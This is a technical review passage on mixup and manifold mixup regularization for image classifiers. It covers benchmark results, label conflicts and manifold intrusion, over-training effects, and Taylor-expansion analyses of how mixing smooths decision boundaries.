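Hidden-layer mixing beat input mixing on all four image benchmarks that Verma and colleagues tried. The table shows test errors for an 18-layer network. SVHN is a set of house-number photos.

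| Dataset | No mixing | Input mixing | Hidden-layer mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.83% | 3.82% | 2.95% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.01% | 22.11% | 20.34% |
| SVHN | 2.89% | 2.76% | 2.27% |
| TinyImageNet | 44.48% | 43.53% | 41.30% |

The CIFAR comparisons somewhat favour hidden-layer mixing. Verma and colleagues tried seven values of α for hidden-layer mixing and chose the best, α = 2, but for input mixing they used the recommended α = 1. In a longer CIFAR-10 run that varied α for both methods, the best accuracies were 97.23% for hidden-layer mixing and 96.84% for input mixing, a gap of about 0.4 points instead of 0.9.

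The method also helped with some kinds of image distortion. Without mixing, a 34-layer network trained on normal CIFAR-100 images correctly classified 53.0% of test images after random rotations of up to 20 degrees. With α = 2, accuracy rose to 56.5% with input mixing and 60.1% with hidden-layer mixing. But on images enlarged from the central 60%, hidden-layer mixing scored 11.5%, below the 12.7% for no mixing.

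Other groups found a much smaller advantage over input mixing, or none. Greenewald and colleagues reached at most 95.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with hidden-layer mixing, 0.1 points above their best with input mixing. In *Noisy Feature Mixup*, Lim, Erichson and colleagues (2021) found the same 0.1-point gap on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 hidden-layer mixing was less accurate than input mixing, at 79.7% against 80.3%. For a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, hidden-layer mixing did not improve accuracy at α = 0.1 and lowered it from 91.3% to 89.0% at α = 2.

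Training time may explain part of the discrepancy. Verma and colleagues trained their 18-layer CIFAR networks for at least 1,200 passes through the data and first cut the learning rate after 400, whereas Greenewald and colleagues first cut it after 100. If hidden-layer mixing does converge more slowly, a short schedule would put it at a disadvantage. Hidden-layer mixing clearly improves on ordinary training in convolutional networks such as these, but its lead over input mixing seems to depend on how the networks are trained.

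### Which layers to mix

El-Laham, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mixup Regularization* that the mixing layer is an additional setting to choose. Verma and colleagues compared ten sets of layers eligible for mixing in an 18-layer network. Layer 0 is the input, and layers 1, 2 and 3 are the outputs of the first three blocks.

| Eligible layers | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
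|---|---|---|
| None | 95.27% | 76.40% |
| 0 | 96.73% | 78.15% |
| 1 | 96.10% | 78.72% |
| 2 | 95.19% | 76.50% |
| 0, 1 | 96.94% | 78.93% |
| 1, 2 | 96.35% | 78.69% |
| 2, 3 | 95.32% | 76.46% |
| 0, 1, 2 | 97.23% | 79.60% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 96.51% | 79.31% |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 96.92% | 80.18% |

Mixing only at layer 2, or only at layers 2 and 3, gave almost exactly the same accuracy as not mixing. The best set of layers on each dataset included the input, and removing it lowered accuracy by about 0.9 points. Most of what researchers report as manifold mixup is therefore a combination of input mixing and hidden-layer mixing. Adding layers 1 and 2 to input mixing raised accuracy by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on CIFAR-100.

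Flattening does not easily explain why deep mixing fails, because flattening should be easiest in deep layers. The layers below the mixing point have the most capacity to rearrange the representations there, and in the MNIST experiments the flattening effect was stronger in a later layer. Verma and colleagues also found that the training loss was lowest when they mixed at the deepest layer, which they took as a sign that deep mixing reduces underfitting. The loss may also be low because the lower layers make the task too easy. If they can give each class a flat, well-separated representation without changing much else, the network satisfies the mixing objective and learns little from it.

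Greenewald and colleagues found the same sensitivity. Their results above come from mixing at either the input or the output of the first block, chosen at random. Accuracy fell when they chose among the outputs of all the blocks, or of the deep blocks only. They concluded that hidden-layer mixing "is not guaranteed to be effective and can require tuning".

### Adding noise to the mixed features

Noisy Feature Mixup, the method that Lim and colleagues proposed, adds one step to the algorithm. After averaging two hidden representations into $\tilde{h}$, it perturbs the result with two kinds of random noise:

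$$\tilde{h}' = (1 + \sigma_{\text{mult}}\,\xi_{\text{mult}}) \odot \tilde{h} + \sigma_{\text{add}}\,\xi_{\text{add}}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each unit's value gets its own multiplier. Multiplicative noise is therefore larger for units with larger values, while additive noise is the same size for all units. The method adds no noise to the labels. It is the same as manifold mixup when both noise levels are zero.

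Mixing moves a representation only along lines towards other examples, whereas noise also moves it sideways. Lim and colleagues derived what this adds to the training objective when the perturbations are small. For a classifier with two classes and independent additive noise of variance 1 before scaling, one of the extra terms is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{add}}^2}{2n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i (1-p_i)\, \|\nabla_k f(x_i)\|^2,$$

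where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of one of the classes and $\nabla_k f$ is the gradient of the network's score with respect to the representation at layer $k$. This is the hidden-layer counterpart of the penalty on large weights that input noise produces in a linear model. It discourages the score from changing quickly in any direction, though the factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ makes it very weak where the network is already confident. A second term penalises or rewards curvature, depending on the sign of the prediction error.

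An experiment by Lim and colleagues on CIFAR-100 separates the effects of mixing and noise. They trained a wide 18-layer network in several ways and tested it on clean images, images with white noise (a random change to every pixel) and images with salt-and-pepper noise (some pixels turned fully dark or bright). The last two columns are for the strongest noise they tried, and all the mixing methods used α = 1.

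| Training method | Clean | White noise | Salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.9% | 23.5% | 15.1% |
| Noise only | 78.1% | 46.6% | 28.4% |
| Input mixing | 80.3% | 33.4% | 16.2% |
| Hidden-layer mixing | 79.7% | 23.8% | 14.8% |
| Hidden-layer mixing with noise | 80.9% | 55.3% | 34.4% |
| Hidden-layer mixing with doubled noise | 80.3% | 66.4% | 44.6% |

Hidden-layer mixing alone improved clean accuracy but gave essentially no protection against random noise, and it did worse than input mixing on all three tests. Injected noise accounts for most of the protection, although combining mixing with noise beat noise alone by 9 points on white noise. We would expect a network trained with random noise to be more accurate under random noise at test time, so these figures are weak evidence about other kinds of change.

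*ShuffleMix* (2023) mixes hidden representations channel by channel and adds the same two kinds of noise as Noisy Feature Mixup. *NoisyMix* (2022) combines Noisy Feature Mixup with ordinary data augmentation and stability training. On a version of CIFAR-100 with corrupted images, augmentation improved accuracy by 17%, compared with about 11% for feature mixing and noise together, and using all the components worked best. This test involved no adversarial attacks, but Lim and colleagues ran PGD and found that Noisy Feature Mixup resisted it better than mixing without noise but less well than adversarial training.

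## When the mixed label is wrong

Mixup assumes that a point partway between two examples should have a label partway between theirs. This assumption is often harmless, because no real input looks like the mixture. But if the mixture falls close to real examples of another class, the network receives contradictory labels for almost the same input. Fitting both labels as well as possible can move the decision boundary towards the real examples, which makes them easier to attack.

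### A three-point example

Suppose each input is a single number and the training set has two examples of class A, at 0 and 2, and one of class B, at 1. The mixing weight is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 (α = 1), and the classifier is flexible enough to make the best possible prediction at each point separately.

There are nine equally likely ordered pairs. Two kinds of mixture land at a point $1-t$, just to the left of B:

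- **A with A.** The pairs (0, 2) and (2, 0) have a combined probability of 2/9, spread evenly over a line of length 2. Their density is therefore 1/9, and their label is 100% A.
- **A with B.** The pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) also have a combined probability of 2/9, but over a line of length 1. Their density is 2/9, and B's share of their label is $1-t$.

The best prediction is the average label, weighted by density:

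$$P(\text{B}) = \frac{\frac{2}{9}(1-t)}{\frac{1}{9}+\frac{2}{9}} = \frac{2}{3}(1-t).$$

B's share falls to 1/2 at $t = 1/4$, so the decision boundary is at 0.75. Without the A–A mixtures, B's share would be $1-t$ and the boundary would be at $t = 1/2$, halfway between the two examples. Mixing A with A therefore halves the distance an attacker must move the B example, from 1/2 to 1/4, and increases the distance for the A examples from 1/2 to 3/4.

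Weaker mixing barely helps. At α = 0.5, the boundary is about 0.27 from B. Stronger mixing is much worse, because the A–A mixtures concentrate around 1 while the A–B mixtures move away towards 0.5 and 1.5. At α = 2, B's share is at most 46% everywhere except at 1 itself, so the best classifier predicts A arbitrarily close to the B example.

A less flexible classifier may lose less of its margin, the distance from the examples to the boundary. In *GenLabel*, Sohn, Shang and colleagues (2022) analysed the same layout with a classifier that has one adjustable parameter and a squared-error loss. The A–A mixtures reduced its margin only from 1/2 to 7/16.

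### Which datasets cause conflicts

Chidambaram and colleagues derived the best prediction for any dataset, assuming a similarly flexible classifier. When the distribution of the mixing weight is symmetric, the probability of class $i$ at a point $x$ is

$$h_i(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{P_{ii} + 2\sum_{j \neq i} S_{ij}}{\sum_{q} \big( P_{qq} + 2\sum_{j \neq q} S_{qj} \big)}.$$

Here $P_{ii}$ is the probability that a mixture of two class-$i$ examples lands within a distance $r$ of $x$. $S_{ij}$ is the same probability for an example of class $i$ mixed with one of class $j$, but with each mixture weighted by its share of class $i$. The factor of 2 accounts for the two orders in which the examples can be drawn, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-point example, the formula gives $\frac{2}{3}(1-t)$.

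On a finite dataset, this ideal classifier always labels its own training examples correctly, because Mixup sometimes pairs an example with itself. These pairings put a positive probability exactly on the example, while the other mixtures spread out along lines. But the ideal prediction may have to jump at the example. A neural network's output is continuous, so the network has to blend the example's label with those of the mixtures around it.

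Chidambaram and colleagues proved that mixup can fail on its own training data when mixtures from one class land on an example of another. They used the three-point dataset and replaced the limit in the formula with a small fixed radius. For any such radius, a large enough α makes the classifier label the B example as A. Pairs of the two different A examples have a probability of 2/9, compared with 1/9 for B paired with itself, and as α grows nearly all of the A mixtures land within the radius of the B example. A's share of the label there then approaches 2/3.

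They also trained a small network with 512 hidden units on the three points. The table shows the probability the network gave to class A.

| α | At 0 (class A) | At 1 (class B) | At 2 (class A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.156 | 0.979 |
| 32 | 1.000 | 0.603 | 0.997 |
| 128 | 1.000 | 0.650 | 0.997 |

The last value for the B example is already close to 2/3. Longer lines fail with milder mixing. With ten points in a row and alternating classes, mixup failed to fit the training data even at α = 1, because the chance of pairing a given example with itself had dropped to 1 in 100. (Ordinary training did not fit that dataset perfectly either.)

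A further theorem rules out these failures if no training example lies on the line between two others when at least one of the two belongs to a different class from its own. The mixup-optimal classifier then gives every training example its correct label with certainty, and its prediction doesn't jump at those examples.

A more general version covers the space between examples. If every mixing line through a point has an end in class $i$, and the point is always closer to that end than to any end in another class, the optimal classifier assigns the point to class $i$. Without conflicts, the margin can be as large as half the distance to the nearest other class. Chidambaram and colleagues illustrated this with two interlocking crescents of points. Ordinary training produced a nearly straight boundary that separated the crescents almost entirely by horizontal position, whereas mixup produced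 a boundary that curved between them.

So the same procedure can widen a margin, narrow it or leave the classifier unchanged, depending on how the data are arranged. For a linear classifier on random Gaussian data with far more dimensions than examples, they proved that mixup and ordinary training very probably find the same boundary.

### Manifold intrusion

Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, had already described such conflicts in images. An even blend of a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 5 can look like an 8, but mixup labels it half 1 and half 5. They call this manifold intrusion, which occurs when a mixture lands on the manifold of real images at a point where the true label differs from the mixed one. They argue that every real image has one correct class, so if a mixture of two different classes is itself a real image, its soft label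 must be wrong, and no classifier can fit both that label and the correct one.

Their remedy, AdaMixUp, learns which mixing weights are safe. One extra network looks at a pair of images and proposes a range of weights. Another, the intrusion discriminator, learns to distinguish mixtures from real images. Joint training pushes the first network towards weights whose mixtures the discriminator can recognise as mixtures. Guo and colleagues compared the methods on eight datasets:

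| Dataset | Ordinary training | Mixup | AdaMixUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.52% | 0.57% | 0.49% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 7.37% | 6.92% | 6.21% |
| SVHN | 4.50% | 3.80% | 3.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.53% | 4.24% | 3.52% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.6% | 21.14% | 20.97% |
| CIFAR-10, a fifth of the data | 7.68% | 7.88% | 6.85% |
| CIFAR-100, a fifth of the data | 28.47% | 29.39% | 26.72% |
| ImageNet, small crops | 53.00% | 54.89% | 49.17% |

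Mixup had a higher test error than ordinary training on four of the eight datasets, and AdaMixUp had the lowest error on all eight. It is less clear whether avoiding intrusion is the reason, because AdaMixUp also trains on the unmixed images, which standard mixup does not. When Guo and colleagues removed the discriminator, the CIFAR-10 error rose only to 3.83%, so more than half of the improvement over mixup remained. The discriminator mattered much more on CIFAR-100, where removing it raised the error to 24.75%.

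Chidambaram and colleagues dispute that intrusion explains why strong mixing hurts on these image benchmarks. They generated nearly even blends (α = 1024) from a fifth of the MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 training images and measured how close any blend came to an image of a third class. The smallest distances were between 11 and 18, which is large enough for a network to fit both the blend's label and the image's. They then trained an 18-layer network on the full datasets at α = 1024. Its accuracy on the original training images was within one percentage point of that of an ordinarily trained network, which would be impossible if many blends contradicted those images' labels.

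Their measurement leaves out conflicts like the one in the three-point example, where both mixed images come from the same class. From the numbers in *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (Baena, Drumetz and Gripon, 2022), the smallest distance between CIFAR-10 training images of different classes is about 13.7. It falls to about 9.1 if each class also includes all the mixtures of its own images. Same-class mixing therefore brings the classes closer together in these real images, but doesn't make them overlap.

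Intrusion is a serious problem in data with few dimensions. Sohn and colleagues used 38 small datasets with at most 20 features and more than two classes. They discarded every mixture whose nearest training example belonged to neither of the two mixed classes. This raised accuracy by more than one percentage point on 24 datasets and changed it by less than that on the other 14. Mixup was 12 points less accurate than ordinary training on one real dataset, and 34 points less accurate on a synthetic one in which each class forms two circles.

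Distant pairs seem to be useful in images. When Baena and colleagues tried the obvious alternative of mixing only nearby examples, they could not beat mixup, or in some cases even ordinary training. Giving distant pairs a smaller weight in the loss worked slightly better than mixup, with an error of 4.03% against 4.13% on CIFAR-10, averaged over 100 runs. They chose the weighting by its test error, so even this small gain may be an overestimate.

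### Labels that change at the wrong rate

A mixed label can be wrong even when no third class is nearby. For example, if two classes in one dimension follow bell curves centred at 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.25, an input at 0.7 has a 96% probability of belonging to the second class. Mixing the two centres to produce that input labels it only 70% second class, because the mixed label changes in a straight line between the centres while the true probability follows an S-shaped curve.

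Sohn and colleagues removed the intruding mixtures, then tested S-shaped labels on 160 small datasets with a logistic regression model. Accuracy rose on 87 datasets, stayed the same on 23 and fell on 50. Straight-line labels are therefore often a poor choice, but no single curve suits every dataset.

GenLabel, their own method, estimates the label from the data. It fits a model of the probability density $p_c(x)$ of each class and gives a mixture the label

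$$y_c = \frac{p_c(\tilde{x})}{\sum_{k} p_k(\tilde{x})}.$$

A blend that falls among the 8s then gets the label 8. Sohn and colleagues report that this labelling improved both accuracy and adversarial robustness on various low-dimensional datasets. However, the label's accuracy depends on the density model. Densities are much harder to estimate for images, so there they propose fitting the density to the hidden representations of a network already trained in the ordinary way.

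### Over-training with mixup

Wrong labels may do more damage the longer training lasts. In *Over-Training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks for up to 1,600 passes through the data, far longer than usual, and mostly without flips, crops or other augmentation. They used an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and a 34-layer network on CIFAR-100, and averaged test accuracy over ten runs for each training length.

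On CIFAR-10, the test error with mixup fell at first but began to rise after about 200 passes through the training data, although the training loss was still falling. The error with ordinary training kept falling, and after about 400 passes mixup no longer had the lower error. The rise began earlier when the training set was smaller. Data augmentation delayed the rise, but it still appeared in runs of up to 7,000 passes on a tenth of CIFAR-10.

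Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to label noise. They argue that the probability of a wrong label for a mixture $\tilde{x}$ is at least

$$\frac{1}{2} \max_j \big| f_j(\tilde{x}) - [\lambda f_j(x) + (1-\lambda) f_j(x')] \big|,$$

where $f_j$ is the true probability of class $j$. Unless the true probabilities change in a straight line between examples, some mixtures have wrong labels. The bound is valid if one draws a class at random from the soft label and another from the true probabilities. Liu and colleagues instead define each label as the most probable class, and the bound can then fail. If a mixture with a 70% cat label really is a cat, the most probable class is correct, but the formula gives a 15% chance of error.

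To explain the timing, they analysed a simpler problem, in which gradient descent fits a linear model to fixed random features. Along each independent direction in the features, their upper bound on the extra error after training time $s$ has the form

$$a\, e^{-2\eta\mu s} + b\,(1 - e^{-\eta\mu s})^2.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\mu$ measures how much the features vary in that direction, $a$ depends on how far the model starts from the correct solution, and $b$ depends on the size of the label errors. The first term shrinks as the model learns the real pattern, and the second grows as it fits the errors. With $a = 4$ and $b = 1$, for example, the sum starts at 4, falls to 0.8 and then rises to 1. A bound that falls and rises doesn't prove the error does the same. The analysis also covers regression, not classification.

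The experiments further support the explanation. When Liu and colleagues switched from mixup to ordinary training at a suitable point, the rise disappeared. In a small regression task, always mixing examples in equal parts, which maximises the label errors, made the turning point come earlier.

Over-training is probably a minor concern in typical image experiments. Verma and colleagues trained a network with input mixing for 2,000 passes through CIFAR-10, and it was still a percentage point more accurate than Zhang and colleagues had reported for a network of the same depth. Higher error on normal images also doesn't necessarily mean less robustness. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, accuracy on images with strong random noise kept improving while accuracy on normal images declined, though they did not test adversarial attacks.

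### How hidden layers can remove conflicts

Input mixing cannot change the positions of the training examples, so mixtures with different labels can fall on the same point. In manifold mixup, the lower layers can move the representations so that this no longer happens.

In the three-point example, the lower layers could compute $h = |x - 1|$. Both A examples then have the representation 1, and B has the representation 0. Every A–A mixture stays at 1, and every A–B mixture has the right label. The boundary is at $h = 1/2$, which corresponds to inputs of 0.5 and 1.5 and restores B's full margin.

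The lower layers could instead compute $h = \min(1,\, 10\,|x-1|)$. The three representations and the mixing loss would be the same as before, but an attacker would have to move B by only 0.05.

The lower layers cannot always remove the conflicts. If these layers are purely linear, the midpoint of two inputs remains the midpoint of their representations, so B stays between the two A examples. Verma and colleagues similarly explain that flattening in real networks was weaker after a single hidden layer because such an early layer cannot separate the classes perfectly.

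The mixing layer can also be too narrow. With three classes and one hidden unit, one class has to lie between the other two, and some mixtures of the outer classes will land on it. This is why the flattening theorem requires at least $d-1$ dimensions for $d$ classes. If the input is one of the layers eligible for mixing, as in the best configurations Verma and colleagues found, any conflicts between pixel mixtures remain.

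Guo and colleagues tried AdaMixUp just before the final layer of an 18-layer network. The error rose from 3.52% to 4.94% on CIFAR-10 and from 20.97% to 22.21% on CIFAR-100, and the discriminator was poor at distinguishing mixed representations from real ones. They concluded that the method could not find mixtures that avoided real examples. But a discriminator may not be a reliable test for wrong labels in a hidden layer, because a mixture of two cats that is indistinguishable from a real cat has the correct label.

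Hidden-layer mixing does not remove the harm from strong mixing either. On TinyImageNet, its accuracy fell from 58.70% at α = 0.2 to 48.14% at α = 2, nearly as large a drop as with input mixing. Label conflicts were probably not the main problem, because mixtures were far from real images on the other image benchmarks. A less likely explanation is that the network failed to rearrange its representations well enough.

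## Why mixing smooths a classifier

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues argued that mixup reduces erratic behaviour between training examples, because it encourages a network to change its predictions in a straight line from one example to the other. Later researchers often describe this as smoothing, but a classifier can be smooth in at least three senses:

- Its confidence changes gradually from one class to the next.
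- Its input gradients are small, so a small change to the input has little effect on the output.
- Its decision boundary is far from the data.

Mixup directly encourages only gradual changes in confidence. Suppose the training set has one cat at 0 and one dog at 1. A mixture at $x$ is labelled $x$ dog and $1-x$ cat, so the best classifier under mixup gives dog a probability of exactly $x$. Ordinary training rewards ever greater confidence on the two original examples, so it might produce the much steeper curve $1/(1+e^{-20(x-1/2)})$.

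| | Steep classifier | Best mixup classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of dog at 0.25 | 0.7% | 25% |
| Slope of the probability at the boundary | 5 | 1 |
| Slope of the probability at the two examples | 0.001 | 1 |
| Distance from each example to the boundary | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Mixup cuts the steepest slope to a fifth, but it raises the slope at the examples themselves about a thousandfold, because the confidence now starts to change as soon as the input leaves the example. The boundary stays where it was. (With more data it can move either way, and in the earlier three-point example it moved towards the class B example.)

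Limited measurements on real networks are consistent with this explanation. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in whether they used mixup, and evaluated both at points on the lines between random training images. At those points, the mixup network had smaller input gradients and less often predicted a class that neither image belonged to. But only mixup trains a network at these points. An attacker starts from a real image, where the gradient could be larger or smaller.

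### Moving an input and keeping its label

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, analysed the smoothing by rewriting mixup as a way of perturbing inputs. The argument works for any loss that is linear in the label, including the cross-entropy. With two classes, let $f(x)$ be the network's score for dog and let $y$ be 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat. The cross-entropy is then

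$$\ell(x, y) = \log\left(1 + e^{f(x)}\right) - y f(x).$$

Because $y$ appears only in the last term, the loss for a soft label splits into two losses for hard labels:

$$\ell(\tilde{x},\, \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j) = \lambda\, \ell(\tilde{x}, y_i) + (1-\lambda)\, \ell(\tilde{x}, y_j).$$

So a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog has the same loss, on average, as the same blend labelled "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 30% of the time. In each case, one example keeps its full label while its input moves towards the other example's.

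It remains to find how far the input moves. An example with a large weight is more likely to be the one that keeps its label, so the density of its weight is the original Beta density multiplied by $\lambda$. This gives a Beta(α + 1, α) distribution. Write $a = 1 - \lambda$ for the share of the distance that the input travels, and $r$ for the random training input it travels towards. The mixup loss is exactly

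$$R_{\text{mix}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{a,\,r}\; \ell\big(x_i + a(r - x_i),\; y_i\big), \qquad a \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha, \alpha+1).$$

The average move is

$$\mathbb{E}[a] = \frac{\alpha}{2\alpha+1},$$

which is 0.14 of the way at α = 0.2, a third of the way at α = 1 and 0.4 of the way at α = 2. At α = 1, a quarter of the inputs end up closer to the other example than to the one whose label they keep.

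Mixup is equivalent to training on noisy inputs with unchanged labels, except that the noise points towards other training examples and is often very large.

### Three penalties

Zhang, Deng and colleagues then approximated the loss near each training example with a second-order Taylor expansion, which uses the slope and curvature at a point to estimate values nearby. Let $p_i$ be the predicted probability of dog at $x_i$, and let $d = r - x_i$. The expansion is

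$$\ell(x_i + a d, y_i) \approx \ell(x_i, y_i) + a\,(p_i - y_i)\, \nabla f(x_i) \cdot d + \frac{a^2}{2}\Big[ p_i(1-p_i)\,(\nabla f(x_i) \cdot d)^2 + (p_i - y_i)\, d^\top \nabla^2 f(x_i)\, d \Big].$$

Averaging over the examples, the distances and the directions gives the ordinary training loss plus three terms:

$$R_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a]}{n} \sum_{i} (p_i - y_i)\, \nabla f(x_i) \cdot (\bar{x} - x_i),$$

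$$R_2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}{2n} \sum_{i} p_i (1-p_i)\, \nabla f(x_i)^\top C_i\, \nabla f(x_i),$$

$$R_3 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}{2n} \sum_{i} (p_i - y_i)\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[ d^\top \nabla^2 f(x_i)\, d \big].$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average training input, and $C_i = \mathbb{E}_r[d d^\top]$ measures how far the other training inputs lie from $x_i$ and in which directions.

The gradient term, $R_1$, depends on the slope of the score in the direction from each example to the average input. For a dog photograph, $p_i - y_i$ is negative. If the score for dog falls in that direction, the product of $p_i - y_i$ and the slope is positive, so the term penalizes a steep fall. If the score rises, the product is negative and the term rewards the rise.

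The squared-gradient term, $R_2$, is never negative. It penalises steep slopes in each direction in proportion to how much the training data vary in that direction. Suppose the top-left pixel is black in every training photograph. It is then black in every mixture too, so neither gradient term discourages the network from being extremely sensitive to that pixel, which an attacker can still change. Gaussian noise would penalise sensitivity to every pixel equally.

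The curvature term, $R_3$, penalises a dog's score for bending downwards and rewards it for bending upwards, and does the reverse for cats. In a network of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, this term is zero almost everywhere, because the network consists of flat pieces joined at sharp bends. A line between two images may cross many of these bends, and the expansion leaves them all out.

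*Enhancing Mixup-based Semi-Supervised Learning with Explicit Lipschitz Regularization* (2020) makes a related claim, that mixup limits how quickly the gradient can change. The proof shows that the mixup loss is a lower bound on the gradient's fastest rate of change. Reducing a lower bound doesn't force the quantity it bounds to fall, so the claim doesn't follow.

### Shrinking the data and adding noise

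Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, independently derived a different expansion. They treat whichever example has the larger weight as the main one and keep the soft labels. If $\bar{\theta}$ is the average of the larger weight, mixup is exactly equivalent to replacing each example with

$$\tilde{x}_i = \bar{x} + \bar{\theta}(x_i - \bar{x}), \qquad \tilde{y}_i = \bar{y} + \bar{\theta}(y_i - \bar{y}),$$

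and then adding random noise, with an average of zero, to both the input and the label. At α = 1, $\bar{\theta}$ is 0.75. Every image moves a quarter of the way towards the average training image, and on CIFAR-10 the label of a cat becomes 77.5% cat and 2.5% each of the other nine classes. This part is the same as label smoothing.

The noise in the input and the label is correlated. When the noise makes a cat image look more like a dog, it also moves the label towards dog. In the second-order expansion, this correlation pulls the slope of the predicted probability towards a slope found in the data, roughly the rate at which labels change with inputs across the training set. Input noise alone would pull the network's slope towards zero. This matches the cat and dog example, where mixup raised a slope that was too flat and lowered one that was too steep.

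In the extreme case of linear least-squares regression with an intercept, Carratino and colleagues proved that mixup does not change the solution. In the formulation by Zhang, Deng and colleagues, at the ordinary solution the gradient term pushes towards a steeper slope and the squared-gradient term pushes towards a flatter one. These effects cancel because the average of $a^2$ is half the average of $a$ for every α.

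The cancellation casts doubt on a simpler penalty that Zhang, Deng and colleagues derived for hidden-layer mixing. For a two-layer network with squared error, they state that mixing the hidden representations adds

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{\lambda^2}\right] \theta^\top \Sigma\, \theta,$$

where $\theta$ holds the output weights, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the hidden representations and $\lambda$ follows Beta(α + 1, α). On its own this would shrink the output weights. But for any fixed hidden representations the output layer is a linear regression, and mixing leaves its solution unchanged. The coefficient is also infinite for any α up to 1. The mistake seems to be a step that divides each mixed input by its own weight, which is harmless only if all the mixtures have the same weight. The general expansion with three terms does carry over to a hidden layer, with gradients and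 distances measured there instead of at the input.

### How well a local expansion describes long moves

A Taylor expansion is reliable for small changes, but mixup makes large ones. In *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026) report a median distance of about 92 between random pairs of CIFAR-10 training images, in the rescaled pixel units that their network receives. At α = 1 the average move is a third of that distance, or about 31 units. The common ℓ2 attack budget of 0.5 is about 2 to 2.5 units on the same scale, so the average move is more than ten times as long as the largest change the attacker may make. Lowering α makes long moves rarer but doesn't remove them.

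Both groups tested their expansions by experiment. Zhang, Deng and colleagues trained a logistic regression model and a small two-layer network on two interlocking crescents of points, once with the true mixup loss and once with the approximation, and the loss curves stayed close. Carratino and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and found that their approximation reproduced mixup's training and test performance, but they had to drop the curvature term because it made training unstable. They acknowledge that the approximation is only good for small perturbations, although it often remains valid for larger ones when a linear layer comes next.

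Similar loss curves don't guarantee similar slopes, and a small example from Hanselle and colleagues makes it possible to check the slopes directly. The dataset has eight examples, four at $x = -1$ and four at $x = 1$. One of the four at −1 has the label 1, and so do three of the four at 1. The model is a logistic regression with an intercept $b$ and a slope $w$:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + wx)}}.$$

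Ordinary training matches the observed rates of 1/4 and 3/4 exactly, with $b = 0$ and $w = \log 3 \approx 1.099$. Mixup places pairs from opposite ends at points $u$ between −1 and 1, where their average label follows the straight line $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{u}{4}$. The logistic curve with slope $\log 3$ meets this line at both ends and in the middle, but lies above it for positive $u$ and below it for negative $u$. Reducing $w$ brings the curve closer to the line. Hanselle and colleagues show that the mixup loss has a positive gradient at $w = \log 3$, so reducing the slope from there lowers the loss.

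They do not calculate the new slope, but solving for it numerically at α = 1 gives 1.087, a fall of only 1%. The predicted probability at $x = 1$ drops from 75% to 74.8%, and the boundary stays at 0.

Mixup has a far larger effect when the labels are certain, as they are in most image datasets. If every point at $x = -1$ has label 0 and every point at $x = 1$ has label 1, ordinary training raises the slope without limit. With mixup, the slope stops at about 3.5, where the prediction at $x = 1$ is 97%. The boundary is again at $x = 0$. The table compares these exact solutions with the two expansions' results on the same data, all at α = 1.

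| Training loss | Slope with label rates 1/4 and 3/4 | Slope with certain labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.10 | No limit |
| Mixup, exact | 1.09 | 3.5 |
| Mixup, expanded around the original examples | 1.35 | No limit |
| Mixup, expanded around the shrunken examples | 1.10 | 4.0 |

The expansion by Zhang, Deng and colleagues, which starts from the original examples, fails on both datasets. With uncertain labels, it raises the slope at every α, whereas mixup lowers it. With certain labels, it misses the effect of mixup entirely. Each of its three terms contains either $p_i - y_i$ or $p_i(1-p_i)$, and both factors vanish as the model becomes confident and correct on its training examples. The true mixup loss does not vanish, because a very confident model makes large errors on blends of those examples.

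The expansion by Carratino and colleagues does much better. Its starting points already include the average shift towards the centre of the data, so the remaining moves are shorter. Its labels are also soft, so extreme confidence increases the loss even at the starting points.

The one-dimensional example shows that the three penalties can be wrong even for a very simple model, though it can't show how large the error is in an image network. Zhang, Deng and colleagues rely on these penalties for their upper bound on an approximate adversarial loss. The more dependable explanation of the smoothing doesn't need an expansion. Mixup trains the network to give intermediate confidence on blended inputs, and a network that jumps from one class to the other fits the blended labels badly.

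### Averaging predictions instead of inputs

El-Laham and colleagues describe mixup in terms of probability distributions. Their method, ProbMix, runs the two original examples through the network separately and combines the two predicted distributions:

$$\tilde{p}(y) \propto p(y \mid x_i)^{\lambda}\; p(y \mid x_j)^{1-\lambda}.$$

For a classifier, this is the same as averaging the scores that go into the softmax. If the scores are a linear function of the input, averaging them gives the same result as averaging the inputs, so ProbMix reduces to ordinary mixup. A version that combines distributions over hidden representations reduces to manifold mixup if those distributions are Gaussian with a fixed variance and the network passes on only their means.

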